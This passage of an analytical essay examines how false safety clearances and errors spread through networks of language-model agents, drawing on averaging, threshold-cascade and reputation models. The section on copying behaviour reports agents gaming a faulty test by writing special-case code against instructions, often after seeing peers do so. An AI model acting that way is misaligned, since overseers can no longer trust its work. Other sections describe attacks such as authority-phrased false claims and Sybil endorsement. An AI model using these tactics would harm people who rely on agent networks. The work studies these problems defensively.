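Copying can also make unrelated mistakes look like agreement. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), when models that had answered wrongly saw their peers agree on a different wrong answer, they switched to it 56.8% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would see a consensus that didn't exist when the models answered alone.

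### Repeated averaging

Agents may also revise their views many times, for example when they exchange risk scores. In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates and perhaps its own. If xⱼ(t) is agent j's estimate in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives it, then

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can reach every other and the estimates don't keep oscillating, they all converge on one value. That value is a weighted average of the first estimates, and the weight of agent j's first estimate is its influence, sⱼ. An agent is influential if influential agents listen to it:

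sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ

In a hub network with nine outer agents, suppose each outer agent gives half its weight to itself and half to the hub, while the hub weighs all ten agents equally, including itself. If s is the share of the final verdict that comes from each outer agent's first opinion, and h is the hub's share, then s = s/2 + h/10, so s = h/5. The ten shares add up to 1, so h + 9h/5 = 1, which gives h = 5/14. The hub's first opinion therefore makes up about 36% of the final verdict, and each outer agent's about 7%.

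Suppose the hub starts certain that R is safe, and each outer agent puts the probability at 0.30. The plain average is 0.37, but the group settles on 0.55.

| Round | Hub's estimate | Each outer agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Final | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In round 2, the hub's estimate rises from 0.37 to 0.62, although nobody has tested R again. Nine agents have just reported 0.65 to the hub, but more than three-quarters of that number comes from the hub's own first opinion. The hub treats the reports as new support, so it counts its opinion twice.

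Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when averaging leads a large group to the truth. They assume that agents start with independent estimates whose errors average out to zero. Under this assumption, the group's estimate converges to the truth as the network grows if and only if the most influential agent's influence shrinks to zero.

The hub network fails this test. With 1,000 outer agents, the hub still has about 33% of the influence, so adding agents barely reduces the effect of its mistakes. Golub and Jackson prove that a small group can cause the same failure if every other agent gives it some minimum share of attention, even indirectly. A few famous testing labs could cause this failure without doing anything wrong. And if all the agents' checks overrate R's safety, averaging will preserve the error however evenly the network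 spreads influence.

### One test heard several times

An agent can also double-count a claim that never returns to the agent that first made it. For example, C can count one test twice if A and B both pass on its result. DeGroot averaging can't correct for this, because its weights stay the same even when opinions rest on the same evidence.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of agents that all read the same feed. More than half accepted a false rumour, both when they voted and when a judge who could see the original material reviewed the decision. The agents' explanations differed but could still depend on the same unsupported inference. Reports on R could likewise look independent if several agents each summarised the same test log.

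Most agents in a large network will never have tested R and may start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) adapts the averaging model to this situation. In this version, the weight of a test depends largely on how many agents it reaches before other tests do, so the final verdict may reflect only a fraction of the evidence. If only the hub and one outer agent had tested R, the other eight would start from the hub's view, and the hub's test would get most of the weight.

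### An agent that never updates

Suppose one outer agent always reports that R is certainly safe, while all the others start out certain that R is unsafe. If that agent updated like the others, its first opinion would count for about 7% of the final verdict. Because it never updates, the others eventually come to share its view completely. The other outer agents have moved more than halfway to that view after 20 rounds and 90% of the way after 63.

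A hub that never updates spreads its view much faster. Each outer agent closes half the remaining gap to that view in every round, so after four rounds it has moved 94% of the way.

The stubborn agent may be honest. It could be a program that reads its verdict from an old memory note and was never designed to revise it. It could also be right, and an agent that saw R pay without approval would gradually persuade the others if it kept its verdict. Averaging gives these two agents the same influence because that influence depends only on persistence. If two stubborn agents disagree, the others settle somewhere between them.

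### Language models don't simply average

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the averaging model on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received two estimates of whether a statement was true, one presented as its own earlier estimate and one from a peer, and then gave a new estimate. The statements included facts, common myths and open questions.

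When the two estimates were far apart, 5% to 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's estimate, which no form of averaging can produce. Most of the models also had a drift of their own, so an exchange could make both agents more confident on average without new evidence. Small drifts add up over many rounds, and in models with strong drift the final estimate hardly depended on the starting one.

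Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. On false statements, the average final probability was 0.73 for groups using Qwen2.5-7B, 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the network moved a given model's final result by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved the result by up to 0.82.

Dhayalkar overstates the case in concluding that network design hardly matters. The simulations measured networks mainly by their connectivity, which in the classical theory affects how fast agents agree. Golub and Jackson had already noted that the speed of agreement doesn't determine whether it is correct. The drift is a more serious problem for the averaging model, and it could be worse for safety claims, because training may enable an agent to recognize a myth as false but can't give it any information about R.

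Stubborn agents also had less influence than the averaging model predicts. Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents with rules fitted to the models' responses. When 10% of the agents always gave a probability of 0.95, the group's average moved by at most 0.15 in 30 rounds. If each agent had averaged equally with one randomly chosen agent per round, the others would have closed nearly 80% of their gap to 0.95. The stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement. For R, this means the network might never reach a verdict, rather than adopt a false one.

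### Visible counts

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied copying on a much larger scale in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents had different ages, countries and musical tastes, and they exchanged no messages.

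Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the songs either in random order (weak influence) or sorted by that number (strong influence). Each model was tested with eight separate groups of 720 agents under each kind of influence, and every group started with no recommendations.

The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations departed from those of independent agents running on the same model. They compared the results with Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people chose songs to download. On average, the language models departed about nine times as far as people under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence.

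Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less affected. Models without this step departed 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far as people. More capable models generally copied less, so newer ones may do better on this task.

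Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. Groups of people tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than those in the first. The language models did not consistently correct themselves, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Being a reasoning model didn't guarantee correction. The groups of models might still have corrected themselves over a longer run.

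The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to different songs and could choose how many to try. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the copying, though the main patterns remained.

Choosing songs is an imperfect stand-in for judging safety because it has no correct answer. An agent that picks a popular song over the one it would have chosen alone hasn't necessarily made a mistake, whereas a claim that R can't pay without approval is either true or false. An agent that uses R may also see it misbehave, and such evidence can end a cascade. On the other hand, an agent could read a song's lyrics before recommending it, but often can't inspect R's payment tool. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often a false clearance would spread or how long it would last.

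The early advantage is more likely to carry over to safety clearances. In the experiment, a song could earn recommendations only from agents that had picked it. A marketplace that sorts agents by number of clearances would work similarly, since an agent that nobody tries can't earn a clearance. How many clearances it takes for the whole network to treat an agent as safe depends on the other agents' acceptance rules.

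### Seeing a message and acting on it

An agent may see many messages but act on only a few. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exposure, the messages an agent could take into account, from influence. In the paper's model, each source gets a score that combines the agent's exposure to it with the source's standing in the network. The agent weighs each source in proportion to that score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of the agent's attention.

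Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, they get 50%, 30% and 20% of the influence. With β = 0.3, the top source gets 81%, and with β = 3 it gets 39%. The graph is the same in all three cases, so an operator that looked only at which agents can message which would miss the difference.

Liu and colleagues measure how much evidence a group uses by its effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared influences. In the ten-agent hub network with DeGroot averaging, this is about 5.8, so ten equally good tests count as fewer than six. If attention is narrow enough and nearly every agent's top source is the same agent, the effective sample size is at most 8, however large the network.

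They tested this with small language models, mostly Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, each of 24 agents held a different clue to a problem, and the agent at the hub was confident and wrong. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy, it raised accuracy by 61 points. Werewolf is closer to the case of R, because the agents had to judge which of the other agents was dangerous.

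The researchers' software chose which messages each agent saw, so the results don't measure how narrowly language models focus when they can see everything. They do show the danger of a system that passes on only the most prominent sources. They also explain why Dhayalkar saw so little effect from the network, since nobody in that study had deliberately put a wrong agent at the hub.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of any source that gets more than its share of attention. This raised accuracy over the discussion from 10% to 61% in the clue task, but only from 5% to 18% in Werewolf. The method suits groups whose members have equally good evidence. If a lab at the hub had run the only real test of R, the method would give that lab no more weight than agents that had tested nothing.

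## How many endorsements tip a network

An agent may believe a claim and start repeating it once enough of its contacts have endorsed it. The number or share of endorsing contacts it requires is its threshold. A Bayesian agent copies others because their earlier verdicts outweigh its own check, but an agent with a threshold counts endorsements without weighing them as evidence.

### Two groups that differ by one agent

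*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) developed this idea for decisions such as whether to join a riot or strike. It also applied the idea to rumours, since some people need to hear a rumour from several others before they believe it enough to spread it.

Suppose 100 agents can all see one another's verdicts on R. One is a liar that clears R whatever the others do. Of the rest, one needs to see a single clearance before it clears R too, another needs two, and so on up to an agent that needs 99. The liar tips the first agent, those two tip the next, and eventually all 100 clear R.

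If the agent that needs one clearance is replaced with a second agent that needs two, the liar's clearance no longer tips any other agent. The average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the number of false clearances falls from 100 to one.

If r(t) is the share of agents that have endorsed the claim by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The claim stops spreading when F(r) = r. In the second group this happens at 1%, because no agent has a threshold of exactly 1%. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what the group did. An operator whose agents have ignored ten false clearances can't infer that the agents are sceptical, because replacing one of them might allow the eleventh to spread.

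### When one endorsement is enough

In a large network, agents see only their own contacts. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out when a claim that starts with a single agent can reach much of such a network. In the model, each agent adopts the claim once a fixed share of its contacts has, and never drops it.

If the network is large and has few links, hardly anyone has two contacts among the first few endorsers. The claim can therefore spread at first only through agents that a single endorsement tips. Let pₖ be the share of agents with k contacts, rₖ the share of those that one endorsing contact tips, and z the average number of contacts. A tiny seed can set off a global cascade if

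Σₖ k(k − 1) pₖ rₖ / z > 1

A link is more likely to lead to an agent with many contacts, so the agent it leads to has k contacts with probability kpₖ/z. If the claim tips that agent, its k − 1 other contacts see a new endorsement. The sum is therefore the average number of new exposures that each exposure causes. When the sum is above 1, exposures multiply, much as infections do in an epidemic.

Suppose every agent has a threshold of 0.18. One endorsement tips an agent with five contacts, since 1/5 is 0.20, but not an agent with six, since 1/6 is about 0.17. So rₖ is 1 for agents with up to five contacts and 0 for agents with more. If links form at random and agents have four contacts on average, those with two, three, four and five contacts add 0.29, 1.17, 2.34 and 3.13 to the sum. Dividing the total by four gives 1.73, which is above 1, so one liar's false clearance can spread across the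 network.

The table gives the result for other random networks. A global cascade from a tiny seed is possible where the number is above 1.

| Average contacts | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.18, cascades are possible when the average number of contacts is between about 1.02 and 5.76. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains that the network breaks into disconnected pieces below the lower limit, while above the upper limit most agents have so many contacts who haven't endorsed the claim that one endorsement isn't enough to persuade them.

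Agents that tip at one endorsement start the cascade. As they endorse the claim, agents with ten or twenty contacts begin to see several endorsements at once and can tip too, even if they would have ignored any single source.

Near the upper limit, most seeds die out, but a rare one can spread very widely. Watts emphasises that the successful seeds may look no different in advance from the failures. An operator could plant twenty false clearances as a test and see them all die out, yet the next one could still spread across the network.

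Watts also found that a network becomes more vulnerable when its agents' thresholds vary more. In a random network where agents have an average of three contacts, if every agent has a threshold of 0.30, the sum is 0.60 and small seeds die out. If half the agents have a threshold of 0.18 and half have 0.42, the average is still 0.30, but the sum rises to 1.05. A marketplace that mixes models with low and high thresholds may therefore be less safe than their average threshold suggests.

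### What a higher threshold costs

Raising every threshold from 0.18 to 0.30 prevents cascades from tiny seeds in all random networks of this kind. But it also stops a true warning that starts with one agent, just as waiting for t sources does. A true claim spreads further than a false one only if more agents start it, and a liar that controls a hundred accounts can match their number.

Which agents an operator should protect also depends on whether the threshold is a share of an agent's contacts or a fixed number. With a threshold of 0.18, an agent with five contacts needs one endorsement and an agent with 100 needs 18, so agents with few contacts are more vulnerable. If every agent instead waits for t sources, an agent with 100 contacts is easier to deceive because more of its contacts might be liars.

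### How one language model responds to a count

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measures how peer support affects a language model's decision to reshare a post. The experiment used mistral:7b, a small open model, and four political posts. Each prompt described the agent as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement", showed it a post, and told it that m of the k peers it followed supported the post. The model had to answer yes or no to resharing it. Baumann and Starnini repeated the question 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

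As the model's contacts increased, the share of them needed to get it to reshare a post fell, but the number needed rose. When two of ten contacts had shared a post, the model reshared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same share, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, the chance of resharing reached one half when 28% to 34% of them, or about six or seven, had shared the post. With 152 contacts, it took only 8% to 12%, or about 12 to 18.

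They then ran full simulations with 1,000 agents. A random set of agents shared the post at the start, and every other agent decided again each time another of its contacts shared it. Repeated decisions add up. If f(m, k) is the chance of resharing at a single decision, an agent that has seen its count rise from one to m has reshared the post with probability

1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k))

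An agent with a 10% chance of resharing at each decision has a 41% chance of resharing at least once in five decisions. Agents that reconsider R after every new clearance would therefore be easier to tip than agents that consider the evidence once.

The table shows the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. These fractions come from a theory that uses only the single-agent measurements. Two of the networks were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third grew by preferential attachment, so a few agents had very many contacts, while the average was about six.

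| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Not reached at 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations gave similar results. The posts needed starting shares of 5.9% to 20.6% on the random network with five contacts and 5.6% to 14.7% on the preferential attachment network. The biggest relative difference was on the sparse network, where the gun post needed a starting share of about 3% instead of 1.6% to reach half the agents.

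A single liar couldn't have reliably tipped any of these networks. The gun post came closest, because an agent with three contacts reshared it 82% of the time after one contact had reshared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On the sparse network, Watts' sum was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others.

The two migration posts differ by one word, but on the two denser networks "stopped" needed about twice as many initial sharers as "limited". If safety claims are as sensitive to wording, a relay that shortens "version 1 cannot make payments without approval" to "R is safe for payments" could change both what the claim means and how far it spreads. Baumann and Starnini used only one wording for each position, so they can't tell whether such differences come from the opinion or the phrasing.

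### What an operator would have to measure

After measuring the responses, Baumann and Starnini could predict cascades on any network with those numbers of contacts without querying the model again. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The predictions were still close, partly because the simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Predicting cascades among agents that remember past dealings with R, or know who endorsed it, would require more measurements.

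The predictions failed when the researchers ignored how many contacts each agent had. On the preferential attachment network, a response averaged over every contact count that occurred predicted that a seed of 1% or less would tip the network, but the real requirement was between 4% and 13%. Only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, yet those contact counts made up 94% of the average. Using the response of one agent with 155 contacts also failed. When the researchers applied it as a share, it predicted that every network would tip from the smallest seed, and when they applied it as a number, it predicted that the post would hardly spread.

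A company that tests its agents in one large group chat could therefore badly misjudge how they would behave with five contacts each. How a platform displays endorsements also matters. Baumann and Starnini point out that it can show them as a number, as a share or not at all, and that the same method can measure the effect of each choice. A marketplace could test "20 agents cleared R" against "20 of 100 agents cleared R" before choosing one.

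The percentages carry over poorly to safety claims. An agent seeking engagement has a reason to share whatever is popular, but an agent about to connect R to a bank account should check whether the claim is true. The prompt also treated sharing as support, so the experiment can't distinguish an agent that believes a post from one that only passes it on. Results from a model of this size are also weak evidence of how the strongest current models would respond.

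### Small teams and their hubs

Many agents work in teams of three to six, where one agent's position can matter more than the number of endorsements. In an early experiment, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) put one agent that spread misinformation among five honest ones, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Over ten rounds, the honest agents' accuracy on factual questions fell from 95.0% to 66.8% in a star network and from 93.5% to 84.2% in a chain. Yu and colleagues attributed the larger drop to the star's greater connectivity. But the attacker was at the centre of the star and at one end of the chain, according to their centrality scores, so its position may explain much of the difference. A fully connected network did better than the star, ending at 80.4%.

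Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, directly tested how an agent's position affects the spread of an error. They used teams built with two common frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, in which a supervisor directs several workers. An error planted in the supervisor reached 100% of the team in both. An error planted in a worker reached 15.9% of the team with CrewAI and 9.7% with LangGraph, because the supervisor had to accept it before it could spread further. For R, this means that a supervisor with a false clearance endangers the whole team, while a worker with the same false clearance usually doesn't.

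In another test, the researchers gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, an average of 89% did. An outdated notice is a fairly good stand-in for an outdated clearance. However, the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, and models usually give more weight to those than to a message from another agent.

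When the error arrived as an ordinary message, a plain false claim rarely affected the final result. When the unverified claim included a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", it affected the result in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% with CrewAI. Clearances normally use this kind of wording, so agents may accept a false clearance more readily than other false statements.

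### An equation for spread without a threshold

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation in which each endorsement has its own chance of succeeding. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where j runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the claim and the second covers new believers. In fully linked groups of five, the best fit was β = 0.37, so an agent that reads three believers has a 75% chance of joining them in the next round.

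Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless codeword and counting how many agents repeated it. This measures how easily text spreads through a team, but agents can't doubt a codeword as they might doubt a safety clearance, because it makes no claim. The equation also fitted the logs of their attacks, though less closely.

When few agents hold the claim, it grows if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages feed back through it. For five agents, it is 4 if everyone is linked, 2 for a hub with four outer agents and 0 for a one-way chain. The test therefore fails for chains. It can never predict growth in one, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the researchers' own chain. Nothing multiplies there, but each agent hands the claim to the next. That is also how a false clearance travels from A to B to C, so an operator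 shouldn't take a low score on this test as evidence that a relay chain is safe.

### A record of where each claim came from

As a defence, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents. It splits every message into single claims and records each claim's source and time, which other claims support or contradict it, and whether anything has confirmed it. The program passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones. It blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones and returns them to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It can mark other claims as uncertain and pass them on, or first check them against a knowledge base.

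The table compares three versions of this defence with three alternatives. Each figure is an average over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A result is safe if it is usable and free of the planted error. Tokens, the units of text that models process, largely determine the cost.

| Defence | Error kept out | Safe result | Tokens per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
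| Record; uncertain claims marked | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Record; hubs' uncertain claims checked | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Record; all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Safety filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Rules on who may pass work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The 32% figure is for self-review. In a separate comparison, teams with no defence kept the error out in only 2.2% of runs. The filter and the routing rules often kept it out by stopping the work altogether. Checking every uncertain claim cost almost three times as much as marking it, and improved the result by five percentage points.

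Recording and checking claims had little effect unless the program also blocked the bad ones. Without blocking, the teams kept the error out in 3.1% of runs. Some results were weaker than the averages, such as with LangGraph, where the cheapest version kept out only 58% of errors presented as company policy.

The defence mostly slowed the error's spread. In the LangGraph teams, the lightest version reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the error at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimate of δ with the defence was zero, so by the researchers' equation the error would keep spreading if the team kept working. Short projects end before that happens, but a claim about R might circulate in a marketplace for months.

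Safety claims would also be harder to check. The researchers' knowledge base covered the facts in their tasks, but "R passed the payment test" would stay uncertain unless the program could access the issuer's records. The mark could still help, since a note that nobody had verified an authorization made a large difference in Hu's experiment.

A confirmed claim could do harm once it goes out of date. If the record lists "R cannot make payments without approval" as confirmed, and R later becomes able to, the program would block a true warning about the change because it contradicts the record. Recording the version with every claim would avoid this, because a statement about version 2 doesn't contradict one about version 1.

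### Copying what others do

Agents can also copy behavior without believing any claim. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which every correct solution failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents could see a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

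The table shows how often agents cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example produced most of the effect, so many of these agents behaved like those in Watts' model that tip after a single endorsement. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

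Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid assigned only the planted neighbours at random, so some of the gap could come from problems on which cheating was easier. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes copying.

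If each agent has six neighbours, Watts' condition reduces to 5r > 1, where r is the share of agents that a single cheating neighbour can tip. A cheat can therefore spread from a tiny seed if r is above 20%. A quarter of the agents never cheated, and if 44% of the rest tipped, r was about 33%. This estimate is rough, because some of the 44% had several cheating neighbours and half the networks were clustered, which the condition doesn't account for. By the same estimate, small seeds would die out if more than about 55% of the agents never copied.

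A cheat, unlike a clearance, gives the next agent a working method. That probably explains why 34% of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged and, in nearly every case, rejected. The effect of the labels is therefore more relevant to a clearance of R. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. Agents might likewise treat others' past use of R as permission to use it, and continue after a lab has withdrawn its approval.

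Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. In the large networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". The agents could have confirmed the warning by running the test. C usually can't check a warning about R so easily, so a warning that arrives after R's clearance might have even less effect.

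## Fake witnesses and captured reputations

Rules that count endorsements work only if different names belong to different parties. If C believes a clearance after hearing it from three sources, a liar that can open three accounts can meet that requirement alone. If C requires ten sources, the liar only has to open seven more accounts. Majority votes have the same weakness, and so does a policy that requires signatures from two of three labs, if anybody can register a lab.

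Accounts like these are Sybil identities, several identities that one party controls and presents as independent. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that computers that know one another only through messages practically can't detect such identities in a large network without a central authority.

### Why strangers can't vet strangers

The only direct way for two accounts to prove that they belong to different parties is to do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, C could send each account a computing puzzle with a deadline. But a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest agent that C wants to admit can solve 100 puzzles in time, so it can pass as 100 agents. C also has to test every account at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to pass the test for any number of accounts, one after another. On a site where new agents join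 all day, C would have to keep retesting everyone.

Agents could share this work by vouching for accounts they have tested. Suppose C accepts any account that three accepted accounts vouch for. An attacker with three accepted accounts can then use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with very little computing power can get three accounts accepted if agents run their tests at different times. With 99 honest agents, it can pass three agents' tests under one name, then three others' under a second name, and so on until C accepts it under 33 names.

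About half of the papers reviewed in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* either recommend certification by a trusted authority or describe the problem without solving it. Certification could eliminate Sybil identities, but only if the authority can ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. Douceur warns that a system can also depend on an authority that its designers overlook. For example, a platform that allows one account per internet address relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and an unrelated change in how they do so can remove the protection.

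Without such a limit, the threshold has to exceed the number of accounts that one party can open. Tran reports an average of 88 accounts per owner on Moltbook. C would therefore need 89 endorsements to rule out that a single average owner had produced them all, and few safe agents would ever collect that many.

### Weighing reports by reputation

Instead of counting accounts, a platform can give more weight to reports from agents with a good reputation. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), designed such a rule for file-sharing networks, where some members supplied fake files. Each member takes the number of good downloads it has had from another member, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides by the total for all members, so that it has one unit of trust to share out.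 If cᵢⱼ is the share that member i gives member j, then j's reputation is

tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ tᵢcᵢⱼ + apⱼ

The sum weights each member's ratings by that member's reputation. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for a few members that the designers trust from the start, and pⱼ is j's share of that fraction. Without the last term, this is the formula for influence in the DeGroot model.

The reserved trust limits groups of liars that rate only one another. Trust enters such a group whenever an honest member rates one of its accounts well, and none leaves. Suppose honest members give the group 2% of their trust. If a = 0, the group eventually holds all the trust in the network. If a = 0.1 and the pre-trusted members are honest, the group's share m settles where

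m = 0.9(m + 0.02(1 − m))

which gives about 15%. The number of accounts doesn't appear in this equation. A group with ten thousand accounts therefore has no more weight in total than a group with ten, unless the extra accounts win extra trust from honest members.

If one of five pre-trusted members joins the liars, however, the liars' share rises to about 32%. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In their simulations, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of members colluded. That result depends on honest pre-trusted members, so it doesn't show that a network of strangers can police itself.

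The rule also assumes that members who supply good files rate others honestly. An agent could summarise documents well for months and then use its reputation to vouch for a dangerous partner. File-sharers can open a file to see whether it is fake, but an agent that has used R for a few routine purchases still doesn't know whether R would pay without approval.

Warnings have little effect under this rule because negative ratings become zero. An agent that saw R make an unapproved payment may give R the same rating as an agent that has never interacted with R. A warning can at most withdraw the trust its author had given R.

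### Scores that depend on who asks

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a reputation rule can resist Sybil identities only if it treats some agents specially. A symmetric rule calculates reputations from the pattern of ratings alone, ignoring the agents' names. An attacker can defeat any such rule by inventing a copy of every other agent and having the copies rate one another and the attacker exactly as the originals do. The most trusted lab then has a perfect copy, and the rule has to give both the same score.

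EigenTrust avoids this problem by treating its pre-trusted members differently. Another solution is to calculate a separate score for each agent that asks. Suppose C treats every rating as a pipe with a limited capacity and calculates how much trust can flow from itself to a witness. If the pipes from honest agents to a liar can carry two units in total, the liar receives at most two, no matter how many accounts it adds behind those pipes. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which rules that use paths or flows resist Sybil identities.

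C would have to calculate the flow to all the witnesses together, because if it scored them separately, each of a thousand fake accounts could receive a score of two. A liar can also lower an honest agent's score if C's trust in that agent runs through the liar. A safe newcomer that nobody has rated gets a score of zero. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found that attackers can still profit from Sybil identities under some reputation mechanisms, and proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

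### Comparing reports with experience

An agent that has dealt with R can check reports about R against its own experience. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2006) modelled this for mobile devices that forward one another's data in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*. An honest agent scores R by the share of good behaviour among its observations, gradually giving older ones less weight. It always counts its own dealings with R, but counts a second-hand report only if the report is within a distance d of its current score.

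In the model, R behaves well with probability θ. The honest agent's only informant is a liar that always reports the worst possible behaviour, a score of zero. Lies make up a share λ of all observations, and each accepted lie counts ω times as much as one of the agent's own dealings. If the agent accepted every lie, its score would settle at

(1 − λ)θ / (1 − λ + ωλ)

If this value is above d, the lies can't hold the score down. As the agent's own dealings raise it past d, the lies start to fail the test, and the score climbs to the true value, θ. The lies can keep a low score in place only if the value is d or less, which happens when

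λ ≥ (θ − d) / (θ − d + ωd)

The table gives this critical share of lies for θ = 0.8.

| Largest accepted difference (d) | Reports count half (ω = 0.5) | Reports count equally (ω = 1) | Reports count double (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 25% | 14% |

These are shares of observations, not of agents. At the middle value of 50%, one liar can reach the critical share by sending reports as often as the honest agent deals with R. Opening more accounts makes this easier because the reports then seem to come from different informants.

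Above the critical share, the agent can hold either the true score or the false one. In one simulation where lies made up 80% of observations, the score moved back and forth between about 0.8 and 0.16. The score could move away from the false value because old observations faded.

The formula applies only if θ is greater than d. When R's true score is within d of zero, the agent accepts the lies from the start, and any amount of lying lowers the score. Mundinger and Le Boudec also assume that the agent judges its own dealings correctly and that the liar always exaggerates as much as possible. A liar that exaggerated less could keep its reports within the accepted distance. But the model also leaves out honest informants, who might help the agent resist the lies.

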